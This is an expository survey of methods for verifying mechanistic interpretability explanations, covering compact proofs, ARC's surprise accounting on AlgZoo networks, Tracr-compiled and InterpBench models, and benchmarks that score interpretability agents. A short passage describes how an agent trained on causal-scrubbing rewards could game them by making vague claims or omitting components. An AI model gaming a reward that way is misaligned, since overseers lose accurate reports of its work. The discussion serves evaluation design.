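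A proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies what it attends to. The networks average 99.92 percent accuracy.

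The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. That takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of how the network works. A mechanistic explanation makes shorter proofs possible. For example, if the network is correct on certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on more varied sequences made from the same numbers. A proof using this fact takes about 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees at least 95.3 percent accuracy on average. Proofs that use the whole explanation take about 2^21 operations, but the guarantee falls to 70.2 percent.

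The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Some variants guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 percent for networks that are almost always right. The head's attention closely follows one simple pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When the team approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

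The tightness of the guarantee can still be used to grade the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got tighter guarantees for the networks that followed the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however people arrived at it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that such proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* objects that a proof must rule out every accidental interaction between parts of the network. ARC prefers best guesses that assume there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out, as people do when they estimate that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. For the largest-of-four task, ARC's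 estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but unlike a proof, the estimate can turn out to be wrong when someone finds a pattern it missed.

### Two ways to grade an estimate

ARC calls an estimate of a network's accuracy mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about the weights instead of running the network on examples. ARC grades these estimates in two ways.

One measure is mean squared error against compute. It averages the squared gap between the estimated and true accuracy over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that a lucky guess doesn't count, and compares the result with the error of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because, for a network that is right 95.3 percent of the time, a thousand random examples typically give an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic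 method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable hints about the network's structure.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence remains:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences along the way. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, these are 256 coincidences of one bit each. Noticing that the final gate is an OR gate adds 1 bit. But an OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so each of the 256 results then counts for only log2(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. Checking this takes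 23 yes-or-no matches between gates, at one bit each, and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 23 bits.

This method penalizes both vague explanations and long lists of separate cases. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

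| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | No |

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update their neurons after each:

h_new = ReLU(W h_old + u x)

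Here x is the new number, h is the list of neuron values, which all start at zero, W and u are weights, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. After the last number, another set of weights converts h into a logit for each position.

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC found weights that solve this perfectly. Neuron 1 takes the new number, subtracts its own old value and adds neuron 2's old value. Neuron 2 does the same with every sign reversed. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second, neuron 1 holds 5 - 3 + 0 = 2, and neuron 2 gets -5 + 3 - 0 = -2, which ReLU turns into 0. The logit for the first position is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which is 2, and the logit for the second is -2. The network correctly picks the first position, where the 3 was.

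The trained network's weights have the same signs, once ARC has rescaled the neurons, but not the same sizes. The logit for the second position minus the logit for the first is

a0 x0 - a1 x1

where x0 and x1 are the two numbers and a0 and a1 are positive. If a0 and a1 were equal, this would be positive exactly when x1 is the smaller number, and the network would always be right. In fact they vary with the input. If every pair (x0, x1) is a point in a plane, the plane divides into six wedges, each with its own a0 and a1. In four of the wedges the coefficients differ, but in a direction that can't change the answer. The other two contain the line x0 = x1, and there the coefficients do need to be equal. Training made them equal to about one part in 2^11, or 2,048.

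The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are nearly equal, in two thin slivers along that line. Each sliver has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians, so together they cover about 1/2,048. ARC draws the test numbers from a normal distribution, which spreads the pairs evenly over the full circle of 2π radians. The error rate should therefore be about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, and the measured rate is very close to this. Measuring accuracy this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of examples, while the derivation takes a handful of operations.

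ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs of ten weights and whether four of them exceed 1 in absolute value. Comparing the coefficients in the first four wedges adds 4 bits. The two near-equalities add about 22, because a match to one part in 2^11 is an 11-bit coincidence. The total is about 40 bits, with almost nothing left to explain. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about as many bits of optimization, mainly to make those coefficients match, though it did not measure this. It therefore considers the network fully understood.

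Going through the wedges one by one is impractical for long lists, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. They derived two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and could roughly match sampling.

### Where the analysis stops

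In the 432-parameter network, the researchers found clear roles for only 5 of the 16 neurons. Two of these keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 stores the old sum of neurons 2 and 4, and neuron 4 stores the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. If the list begins 3, 1, 5, the two neurons hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 0, then 3 and 2. Once a positive number has appeared, their sum is always the largest number so far, and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds the previous largest.

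Neurons 1 and 6 build on these two to track the largest number with one recent number left out. This helps because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC's researchers built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions and is 99 percent accurate. But it needs 22 neurons, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. They also didn't work out how the errors in their approximations add up. They have a good algorithm for the task but can't derive the trained network's 95.3 percent accuracy from it.

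Two readers worked on the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the activations of four neurons are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2 percent of the variance in those neurons, but closer to 95 percent in some subsets of the data. The reader had only partly traced the formula to the network's weights and had not examined most of the other neurons.

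The other reader, Martin Keane, set all but the two largest numbers to zero and found that the network then makes no mistakes. On these simplified lists, the neurons' values follow a spiral over time, and the angle along the spiral encodes the position. A smaller correction depends on which of the two numbers came first. When asked to deduce an accuracy estimate from the weights, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the network to a linear formula for each arrangement of the two numbers. This is progress, but it can't predict how often the network makes mistakes on ordinary lists, because those mistakes depend on the other eight numbers, which the analysis sets to zero.

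No one seems to have published a solution since, whether found by people or by AI. The problem is suitable for agents because a program can score any attempt. The software library *candle-mi 0.1.8* implements both of ARC's measures for these networks.

ARC argues that explaining networks with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully explain one with billions. It thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex networks and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Shlegeris, in response to similar difficulties, concludes instead that researchers should stop aiming for faithful explanations and judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. ARC regards the hand analysis as a warm-up, and has since described a plan for algorithms that estimate a network's behavior from its weights, including how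 often it would do something catastrophic, without needing to see a single example. These algorithms may never produce anything a person would recognize as an explanation.

### What "verified" can mean for a reference answer

If reference answers had to meet ARC's standard, there would be almost none to use. Most uses can accept a weaker standard, but then "verified" has to refer to particular claims. Ablation or patching can support the claim that a component matters. Showing that a circuit contains everything relevant requires testing the whole circuit, and the indirect object identification circuit has failed such tests. Claims about what a component does need causal scrubbing or a hand-written replacement. Each result holds only for the inputs and settings tested.

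Partial verification is enough for testing agents if the grader scores only the claims that have passed a suitable check. For example, a grader can use the indirect object circuit to test whether an agent finds the name movers, but it can't fairly penalize the agent for naming extra heads, because the published list may be incomplete. Errors in the reference answer would hardly affect a comparison between two weak agents, but they could reverse the ranking of two strong ones. If 2 of 20 statements are wrong, an agent that gets everything right scores 90 percent, while one that repeats the published paper from memory scores 100.

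Training requires more verification, because an agent learns whatever earns the reward, including the mistakes in the reference answer. An agent can also exploit a reward based on one of the checks. If trained to get high causal scrubbing scores, it could learn to make vague claims or to leave out components that oppose the behavior. Compact proofs are harder to exploit, since a valid proof can't overstate a network's accuracy. ARC's estimates are also harder to exploit if a program compares them with the true accuracy on many networks. But both methods reward an agent for predicting accuracy, which it might learn to do without explaining anything to a person. So far, both have succeeded only on networks far smaller than GPT-2 small.

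## Models built so that their mechanism is known in advance

A human explanation of a trained network is hard to verify because it is worked out after training. Researchers can reverse the order by writing an algorithm first and building a network that carries it out. The algorithm then serves as the reference answer for how the network works.

### A programming language for transformers

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and computes further sequences of the same length.

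Elementwise operations treat each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, the expression `tokens == "x"` turns the input `x a c x` into `1 0 0 1`. Two operations, select and aggregate, together move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select compares every pair of positions and records which pairs meet some condition. Aggregate then gives each position the average of the values at the positions selected for it. A program can reverse a word by having each position select the one equally far from the other end and copy the letter there.

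RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. To check that training can produce a network that follows a RASP program, Weiss and colleagues trained a small transformer to match both the outputs and the attention patterns of one of their programs. It reached 99.9 percent accuracy.

### Compiling a running fraction

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use a three-line program called frac_prevs as their main example. It computes the running fraction of x's, the task that Khan and colleagues also use to illustrate role explanations:

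```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1. The second has every position select itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the marks over that selection. For the input x a c x, the steps are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
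| Positions selected | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps. First, it builds a graph of which variables depend on which. Second, it lists the values each variable can take. The variable is_x can be 0 or 1, and for inputs of at most four tokens, frac_prevs can be any of seven fractions from 0 to 1. Third, it translates each operation separately. The is_x operation becomes an MLP, and the select and aggregate lines together become one attention head.

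The fourth step arranges these components in layers. The MLP has to come before the head that reads its output, but Tracr's transformers always start with attention and end with an MLP. The compiled model therefore has two layers, and its first attention block and last MLP do nothing. The fifth step lays out the residual stream, which holds 14 numbers for each position. Twelve encode the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs, and no other variable uses their places. The last step fills in the weight matrices.

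An attention head divides its attention according to scores, so to make a head average over a selection, Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and all others 0. The head's softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so at position 2 the three selected tokens each get a third of the attention and the last token gets almost none. A special token at the start of every input gets a score of 50, so a position that selects nothing attends to that token.

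A compiled model can use the same start token to count the positions in a selection. A head attends equally to the w selected positions and the start token, so the start token receives 1/(1 + w) of the attention. An MLP then converts this share back into w. If three positions match, the share is 1/4, which the MLP converts to 1/(1/4) - 1 = 3. An agent that looked only at the head's attention pattern could easily miss that the model is counting.

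Writing RASP programs is slow because they require different solutions from programs in ordinary languages. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, assembled 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers, partly by asking language models to write the programs. Most of the programs are short, with about six RASP operations, though the longest has 43. Each program had to run without errors, match a Python version on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validity check and compile. The compiled transformer then had to give the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs. With five attempts at each task, GPT-4-turbo wrote 57 of 101 programs (56 percent) correctly in RASP, compared with 96 percent in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer expected later models to do better.

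### Why compiled weights are too clean

Most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so printing the stream nearly reveals the program. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. An agent that does well on compiled models may only have learned to exploit their sparsity and separation.

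Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend compiled models for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. They argue that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so failure on a compiled model is evidence against the method. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, because a method might depend on some property that only trained networks have.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to map the stream to fewer dimensions while keeping each layer's output close to the original. Six dimensions were enough for the running fraction. In a version with eight, the compression kept the information about x and discarded the identity of the other tokens.

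Compressing a program that sorts numbers was less successful. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original model stores each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model apparently stores it as a single quantity. The compiler's labels no longer exactly described the network, even though training could change only one matrix.

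### Training a network to keep its circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a transformer from scratch and penalize it for departing from the compiled circuit. The transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, while a compiled model usually has one or two. They pair each compiled head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the trained transformer and leave the rest unpaired.

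Training relies on the same swap as activation patching. Let H be the compiled transformer and T the one in training. Write H(b; V ← s) for the output of H on a base input b when component V's output comes from a run on another input s. The loss has three terms:

matching = Loss( H(b; V ← s), T(b; V′ ← s) )

strictness = Loss( y, T(b; U ← s) )

behavior = Loss( y, T(b) )

V′ is the component of T paired with V, U is a spare component of T, and y is the correct output for b. Loss measures how far apart two outputs are, using cross-entropy for categories and squared error for numbers.

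The matching term makes each paired component carry the right information. In the running fraction example, the base input could be x a c x and the second input c x x a. If the first MLP's output is taken from the second input, the compiled model receives the marks 0 1 1 0 and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new network must produce the same output after the same swap. If its attention head used the tokens directly instead of the MLP's output, the swap would not change the network's output, and the loss would be high.

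The strictness term stops spare components from affecting the answer. If a spare head's output is replaced with its output on c x x a, the network must still output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. An earlier method, interchange intervention training, lacks this term and never swaps spare components. For example, a network trained to compute 3x + 2 might have one paired component and two spare ones. The paired component could compute 3x + 2 while the spare ones add x and -x. The answer would always be right and the matching loss would be zero, but swapping either spare component alone would change the output.

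The behavior term trains the model to answer correctly when nothing is swapped. The method is called strict interchange intervention training because it adds the strictness term to the other two.

Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both kinds of swap test on all validation inputs. In further tests, swapping a spare component changed the answer in at most 9 percent of cases, and usually in none. In models trained without the strictness term, spare components often affected the answer. The distinction between components inside and outside the circuit is much less clear in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Swapping a head in the published circuit changed the answer in 2.8 percent of cases on average, compared with 0.9 percent for other heads, and some heads outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it.

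The main models do worse on a test they were not trained to pass. When Gupta and colleagues simultaneously replaced the outputs of all spare components with their averages, accuracy on the running fraction fell to zero, counting only answers within 0.05 as correct. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues used this kind of averaging to measure faithfulness, so a circuit known by construction can fail a standard faithfulness test.

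Averaging, like other ablations, may put the network into an unusual state. Spare components could also have learned to back each other up, because training swapped only one of them at a time. For 69 later models, the team discouraged this by swapping a random half of the spare components together. Setting single components to zero also revealed effects outside the circuit, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may be "not entirely true". A reference answer for one of these models should therefore state that it holds for swaps between ordinary inputs. Otherwise, a grader could mark an agent wrong for correctly reporting that a spare component matters when it is set to zero.

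### How natural the trained networks are

Gupta and colleagues measured realism by comparing their models with transformers trained ordinarily on the same tasks. They first compared the distribution of weights in the running-fraction network with that of its ordinarily trained counterpart. They then ran the pruning program ACDC on both kinds of model at different thresholds, replaced the output of each rejected component with its average, and recorded the remaining accuracy. If two networks are alike, their accuracy should rise and fall together as the threshold changes.

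| Compared with an ordinarily trained network | Compiled model | InterpBench model |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between weight distributions (0 = identical) | 6.87 | 0.16 |
| Correlation of accuracy after pruning (1 = perfect) | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Both results favor InterpBench, but neither provides much evidence about large models. Shuffling all the weights in a network would destroy its mechanism without changing the weight distribution, so similar distributions don't imply similar mechanisms. The comparison networks are also tiny and trained on a single task, so the results show only that InterpBench models resemble other toy networks.

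Circuit-finding scores also differ between compiled models and InterpBench models. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a random part of the true circuit above a random part outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC scored at least as high on the compiled model as on the InterpBench model for finding components on almost every task, and for finding connections on all but five tasks. A benchmark of compiled models would therefore tend to make ACDC look better than it is.

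An earlier comparison, mostly on hand-analyzed circuits, found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. On InterpBench, however, a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 percent of the time. By the same measure, ACDC beats edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, 91 percent of the time. An improved version of edge attribution patching is statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

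This ranking may be partly due to how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients are very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap test. Small gradients would handicap methods that depend on them. Lindner and colleagues worried about this kind of problem, in which a good method fails because an artificial model lacks something that ordinary models have.

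### From circuits to role labels

InterpBench records which components belong to a circuit but doesn't describe their roles in words. Khan and colleagues added these descriptions to create AgenticInterpBench, which covers 84 circuits with 163 components. They excluded InterpBench's models of indirect object identification to keep agents from answering from memory.

The labels come from the RASP programs. InterpBench records which trained component corresponds to which variable, so a person can look up the variable and describe what it does. In the running-fraction network, is_x corresponds to the first layer's MLP and frac_prevs to head 2 in the second layer. Each component gets a one-sentence description and one of five role types:

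| Role type | Kind of component | Number | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | 72 | Converts the value at each position into another value | Squaring a number |
| Combiner | MLP | 33 | Merges two or more earlier results | Subtracting one fraction from another |
| Indicator | MLP | 15 | Gives a yes-or-no signal about a token | Marking each x |
| Aggregator | Attention head | 32 | Summarizes several positions | Computing a running fraction |
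| Router | Attention head | 11 | Moves a value to another position | Reversing a sequence |

An agent receives the circuit and five input-output examples. It has to give each component's type and role and describe the overall task.

The written descriptions are a better test than the role types, which are easier to guess because each type occurs in only one kind of component. An agent that called every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right on 104 of the 163 components, or 64 percent, without running an experiment. The four agents that Khan and colleagues tested scored between 67 and 79 percent on role types.

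Many of the circuits are also very simple, with 1.94 components on average and ten at most. Of the 59 InterpBench tasks that come from TracrBench, about 40 only apply one function to each element, such as taking its cosine or checking whether it is prime. A single MLP can do this, so explaining the component amounts to naming the task, and the five examples may be enough to do that.

The reference answers also describe only whole components. Training ensures that head 2 produces the running fraction, but it doesn't control how the head splits this computation between choosing where to attend and transforming what it copies. An agent that investigated this split would be doing useful interpretability work, but there would be no known answer to score it against.

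### Functions with no network inside

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that replaces the network with more than 2,000 functions. An agent can study them only by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. About half work on numbers and half on strings of letters. In a smaller group, the language model Vicuna-13B imitates part of a network, for instance by scoring how closely a word relates to road transport.

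Some functions have complications that also occur in real networks, such as added noise, a combination of two operations, or different behavior on some inputs. One function returns a country's capital but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. An agent that tests it only on Japan and France will miss the exception.

The scoring depends on the type of function. For numeric functions, the agent writes code, and its mean squared error must be less than a tenth of the function's mean square. For string functions, the code must reproduce the output exactly on ten test inputs. When the agent describes a function in words, a second language model reads the description and picks which of three examples fits it, so a random guess is right a third of the time. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that this last test is lenient toward vague descriptions.

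In 2023 the best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. Even when it got close, it could miss details. For the road transport function, it found scores of 0.98 for "bus", 0.13 for "train" and almost zero for "boat". It concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, a category that wrongly includes trains.

FIND tests whether an agent can choose informative experiments and generalize from the results, skills it also needs when studying a model component. It can't test whether the agent has found a mechanism, because two sorting algorithms that always give the same output count as the same function in FIND, even though they would be different mechanisms in a transformer.

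### Cheap cases and missing mechanisms

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva used InterpBench's technique to make 100 different networks from each program, and all 600 are at least 96 percent accurate. Because all the networks do the same task, an agent would have to look inside one to learn whether it sorts or counts.

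The programs and labels in AgenticInterpBench are public, so future agents may have been trained on them. Researchers can also reduce the risk of memorization by continuing to make new cases. The main InterpBench models usually took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor, which is far less time than a hand analysis takes.

The networks are tiny, however. Even InterpBench's model of indirect object identification, which follows a simplified version of the human explanation, has only six layers with four heads each. Each network also does only one task, so an agent never has to separate the different jobs that one component may do in a language model. Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits into one network, which would make the cases harder and provide more of them.

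A more basic limit is that these networks contain only mechanisms someone thought to write. The obvious RASP program for modular addition adds the two numbers and takes the remainder. Tracr would turn that operation into a lookup table with an entry for every possible pair. Ordinary training instead produced the circle mechanism, which a benchmark of human-written programs probably would not have included before Nanda and colleagues found it.

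Some mechanisms can't be written in RASP. A RASP selection either includes a position or leaves it out, so it can't express the graded attention of the largest-of-four networks. RASP also produces definite outputs, while language models produce probabilities, and many of their components, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, only make a word somewhat more or less likely.

Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, and this seems right for InterpBench models too. Two of the agents that Khan and colleagues tested described components almost equally well on the 84 circuits. But on a ten-component circuit from the language model Llama-3-8B, one agent described eight components correctly and the other only one.

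## Scoring agents against known mechanisms

Researchers first used hand-analyzed circuits to score localization software. In 2023 they introduced ACDC, which prunes connections, and tested it on tasks with published circuits by measuring how much of each circuit it recovered. This scoring is easy to automate because each connection is either in the published circuit or not. Explanations of a component's role are harder to score because two correct descriptions of the same attention head may share few words. Two groups published methods for scoring them in 2026, and a third tried checking the agents' experiments instead of their conclusions.

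### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues collected six published circuit analyses and had an agent explain the same components again without seeing the published roles.

| Task | What the model has to complete | Model | Components | Roles | Share with the most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "John gave a drink to" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
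| Greater-than | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | The last letter of "CEO", given the full title | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colored objects | The color of one object from a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | "Box F contains the" | Llama-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

The last column shows roughly what an agent could score by explaining every component the same way. The greater-than circuit is easier still, because all eight heads find the starting year and all four MLPs raise the probability of later years, so an agent only has to tell a head from an MLP to assign the roles. In the Llama-7B circuit, head 11.23 appears under three of the four roles, so matching it to any one of them leaves out the other two.

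The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time. It can look up where a head attends, patch a component's output between any two prompts, and list the position of each token. It can also use the logit lens, which passes a component's output straight to the model's final layer to show which words that output makes more likely.

In one run, the agent studied head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small. It started with attention patterns and logit lens results for ten prompts. In these, the head attended to the recipient (with a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph" when Gregory is the giver), and its output strongly favored that name. The agent wrote down five hypotheses. The head might select the recipient of a gift, for example, or whoever isn't acting, or just a name in a certain position. To distinguish between them, the agent wrote prompts with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), swapped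 the order of the names, added a third person and tried companies instead of people. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting after verbs like "give" and "send", and that it ignores companies.

This is close to the published role, but the agent also concluded that the head carries structural information and not the identity of the name. That conclusion conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that name movers copy whatever name they attend to, and with the agent's own logit lens results.

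### Counting the matches

A judge model, GPT-5, matches each of the agent's explanations to the closest human explanation from the same circuit. Because the judge must pick one, an explanation with errors can still count as correct if it is closer to the right role than to the others. The agent's mistake about head 9.9 may therefore not have lowered its score.

Component functionality accuracy, the simplest of the three measures, is the share of components that the judge matches to the right role. For the other two measures, Claude first sorts the components into groups based on their explanations, without running more experiments. Cluster functionality accuracy measures whether each group's description fits its members. Component assignment accuracy measures whether the agent grouped the components as the human researchers did, regardless of the descriptions.

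The acronym circuit is small enough to work through by hand. Its published analysis has four heads that copy letters (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4), three that pass information from word to word (1.0, 2.2 and 4.11) and one, 5.8, that connects the two groups. Suppose an agent gets everything right except that it puts 11.4 together with 5.8:

| Agent's group | Best human counterpart | Heads in agreement |
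|---|---|---|
| 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 | Letter copying | 3 |
| 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 | Word to word | 3 |
| 11.4, 5.8 | Connecting | 1 |

Component assignment accuracy is the share of heads that agree when each of the agent's groups is paired with a different human group to maximize agreement. Here, 7 of 8 heads agree, or 88 percent. Cluster functionality accuracy is the average, over groups, of the share of heads that fit the function the judge matches to the group's description. If the judge decides that the description of the mixed group fits letter copying, half of that group is right, and the score is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 83 percent. Because every group has equal weight, one misplaced head lowers this score more in a small group than in a large one.

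### More experiments, similar scores

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot system. In the one-shot system, the same language model received the results of a standard set of measurements on ten prompts, including patching with randomly chosen second prompts, and had to explain the component from those results alone. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds of analysis per component, yet it did about as well as the one-shot system. Both did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human analyses.

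The run on head 9.9 suggests one reason. Before the agent chose any experiments, the opening measurements already showed which name the head attends to and which name it promotes, and the agent's first hypothesis was that the head identifies recipients. Its later experiments established how far this behavior extends, but the judge can pick the right role out of six without that information. Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's ability to test and revise its ideas as a real advantage that scoring the final answer gives no credit for.

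Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, get a more favorable result for repeated testing. They study sparse autoencoders, networks that split a layer's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Their agent drafts an explanation of a feature, tests it on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, and revises it. For one feature, the explanation changed from "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting" to informal French in text about those topics. A revised explanation beat the first draft for 79 percent of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for about 64 percent of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini.

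These figures are less impressive than they look. Each comparison included one first draft and up to four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would win 80 percent of the time. The agent also wrote its revisions to improve on the same seven measures used to pick the winner. Without known answers to check against, it is hard to tell whether the revised explanations were more often true.

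### Memory and guesswork

A language model trained on the published analysis of a circuit may be able to identify its components without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, with no web access, to describe the indirect object circuit. It correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads by layer and number. Its only error in these lists was adding two extra duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, was less accurate. It got several heads right but wrongly credited the work to Anthropic and gave the wrong number for one S-inhibition head.

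The agent's ordinary behavior did not reveal this. During the analysis, Claude never said that it recognized the task, it mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary, and its explanations still contained mistakes. Terms like "name mover" appeared only occasionally in the one-shot system's output. Someone who hadn't asked the model directly could easily have taken its score as a measure of research skill.

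Claude didn't recall the published findings on the entity tracking circuit, and told the team so each time they asked. It then said such a circuit would have to link each object to its box, find the box in question, and copy the object to the output, which is broadly what the human researchers had found. Guessing well is a useful skill for an interpretability agent, but a benchmark that rewards it can't show whether the agent would notice when a network does something less obvious, such as adding numbers on a circle.

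To find out how much the systems relied on the evidence, the team corrupted it. For each experimental result they made a shuffled copy and showed the system a mixture,

(1 - α) × original + α × shuffled

where α is the noise level. They did this for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with α at 0 and at six values from 0.5 to 1. Accuracy hardly changed until α passed about 0.7 and then fell substantially for both systems.

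The fall at high noise shows that neither system was only reciting the paper, because bad data would not have changed a recited answer. The flat part is harder to interpret, because the pattern may still be recoverable from the noisy data. Suppose head 9.9 gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention, and the shuffle moves that value to "store". At α = 0.7 the system receives about 0.24 on "Mary" and 0.56 on "store", which is misleading for that prompt. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the 0.56 lands on a different kind of word each time, while the recipient always gets 0.24. A careful reader of ten prompts could still find the pattern, but so could a system relying on prior knowledge of it, and the test can't distinguish the two.

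It also can't measure how much memory adds when the data are clean, because a model may have memorized the right answer and still abandon it when every experiment contradicts it. A sharper test would give the agent the measurements for head 2.2 but label them as head 9.9. An agent relying on memory would call the head a name mover, while one relying on the evidence would call it a previous token head. This test only works for circuits the model has memorized, so it would not detect good guesses about the others.

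Haklay and colleagues also question some of the human labels. They propose a measure that swaps components and checks whether the model's behavior changes, so it needs no labels.

### Circuits with no published explanation

Khan and colleagues reduce the memory problem by using AgenticInterpBench, their collection of 84 small circuits built to follow known programs. Their agent, HyVE (for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), works through a fixed loop for each component:

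1. Observe: plan some measurements, write code for them, run it and summarize the result.
2. Hypothesize: propose a role that fits the observations.
3. Validate: plan an intervention, such as patching, that could prove the hypothesis wrong, run it, and decide whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. An ambiguous result counts as a refutation.

After a refutation, the agent returns to the second step, with a limit of three hypotheses per component. It sees the five role types only at the end, so they can't influence its hypotheses.

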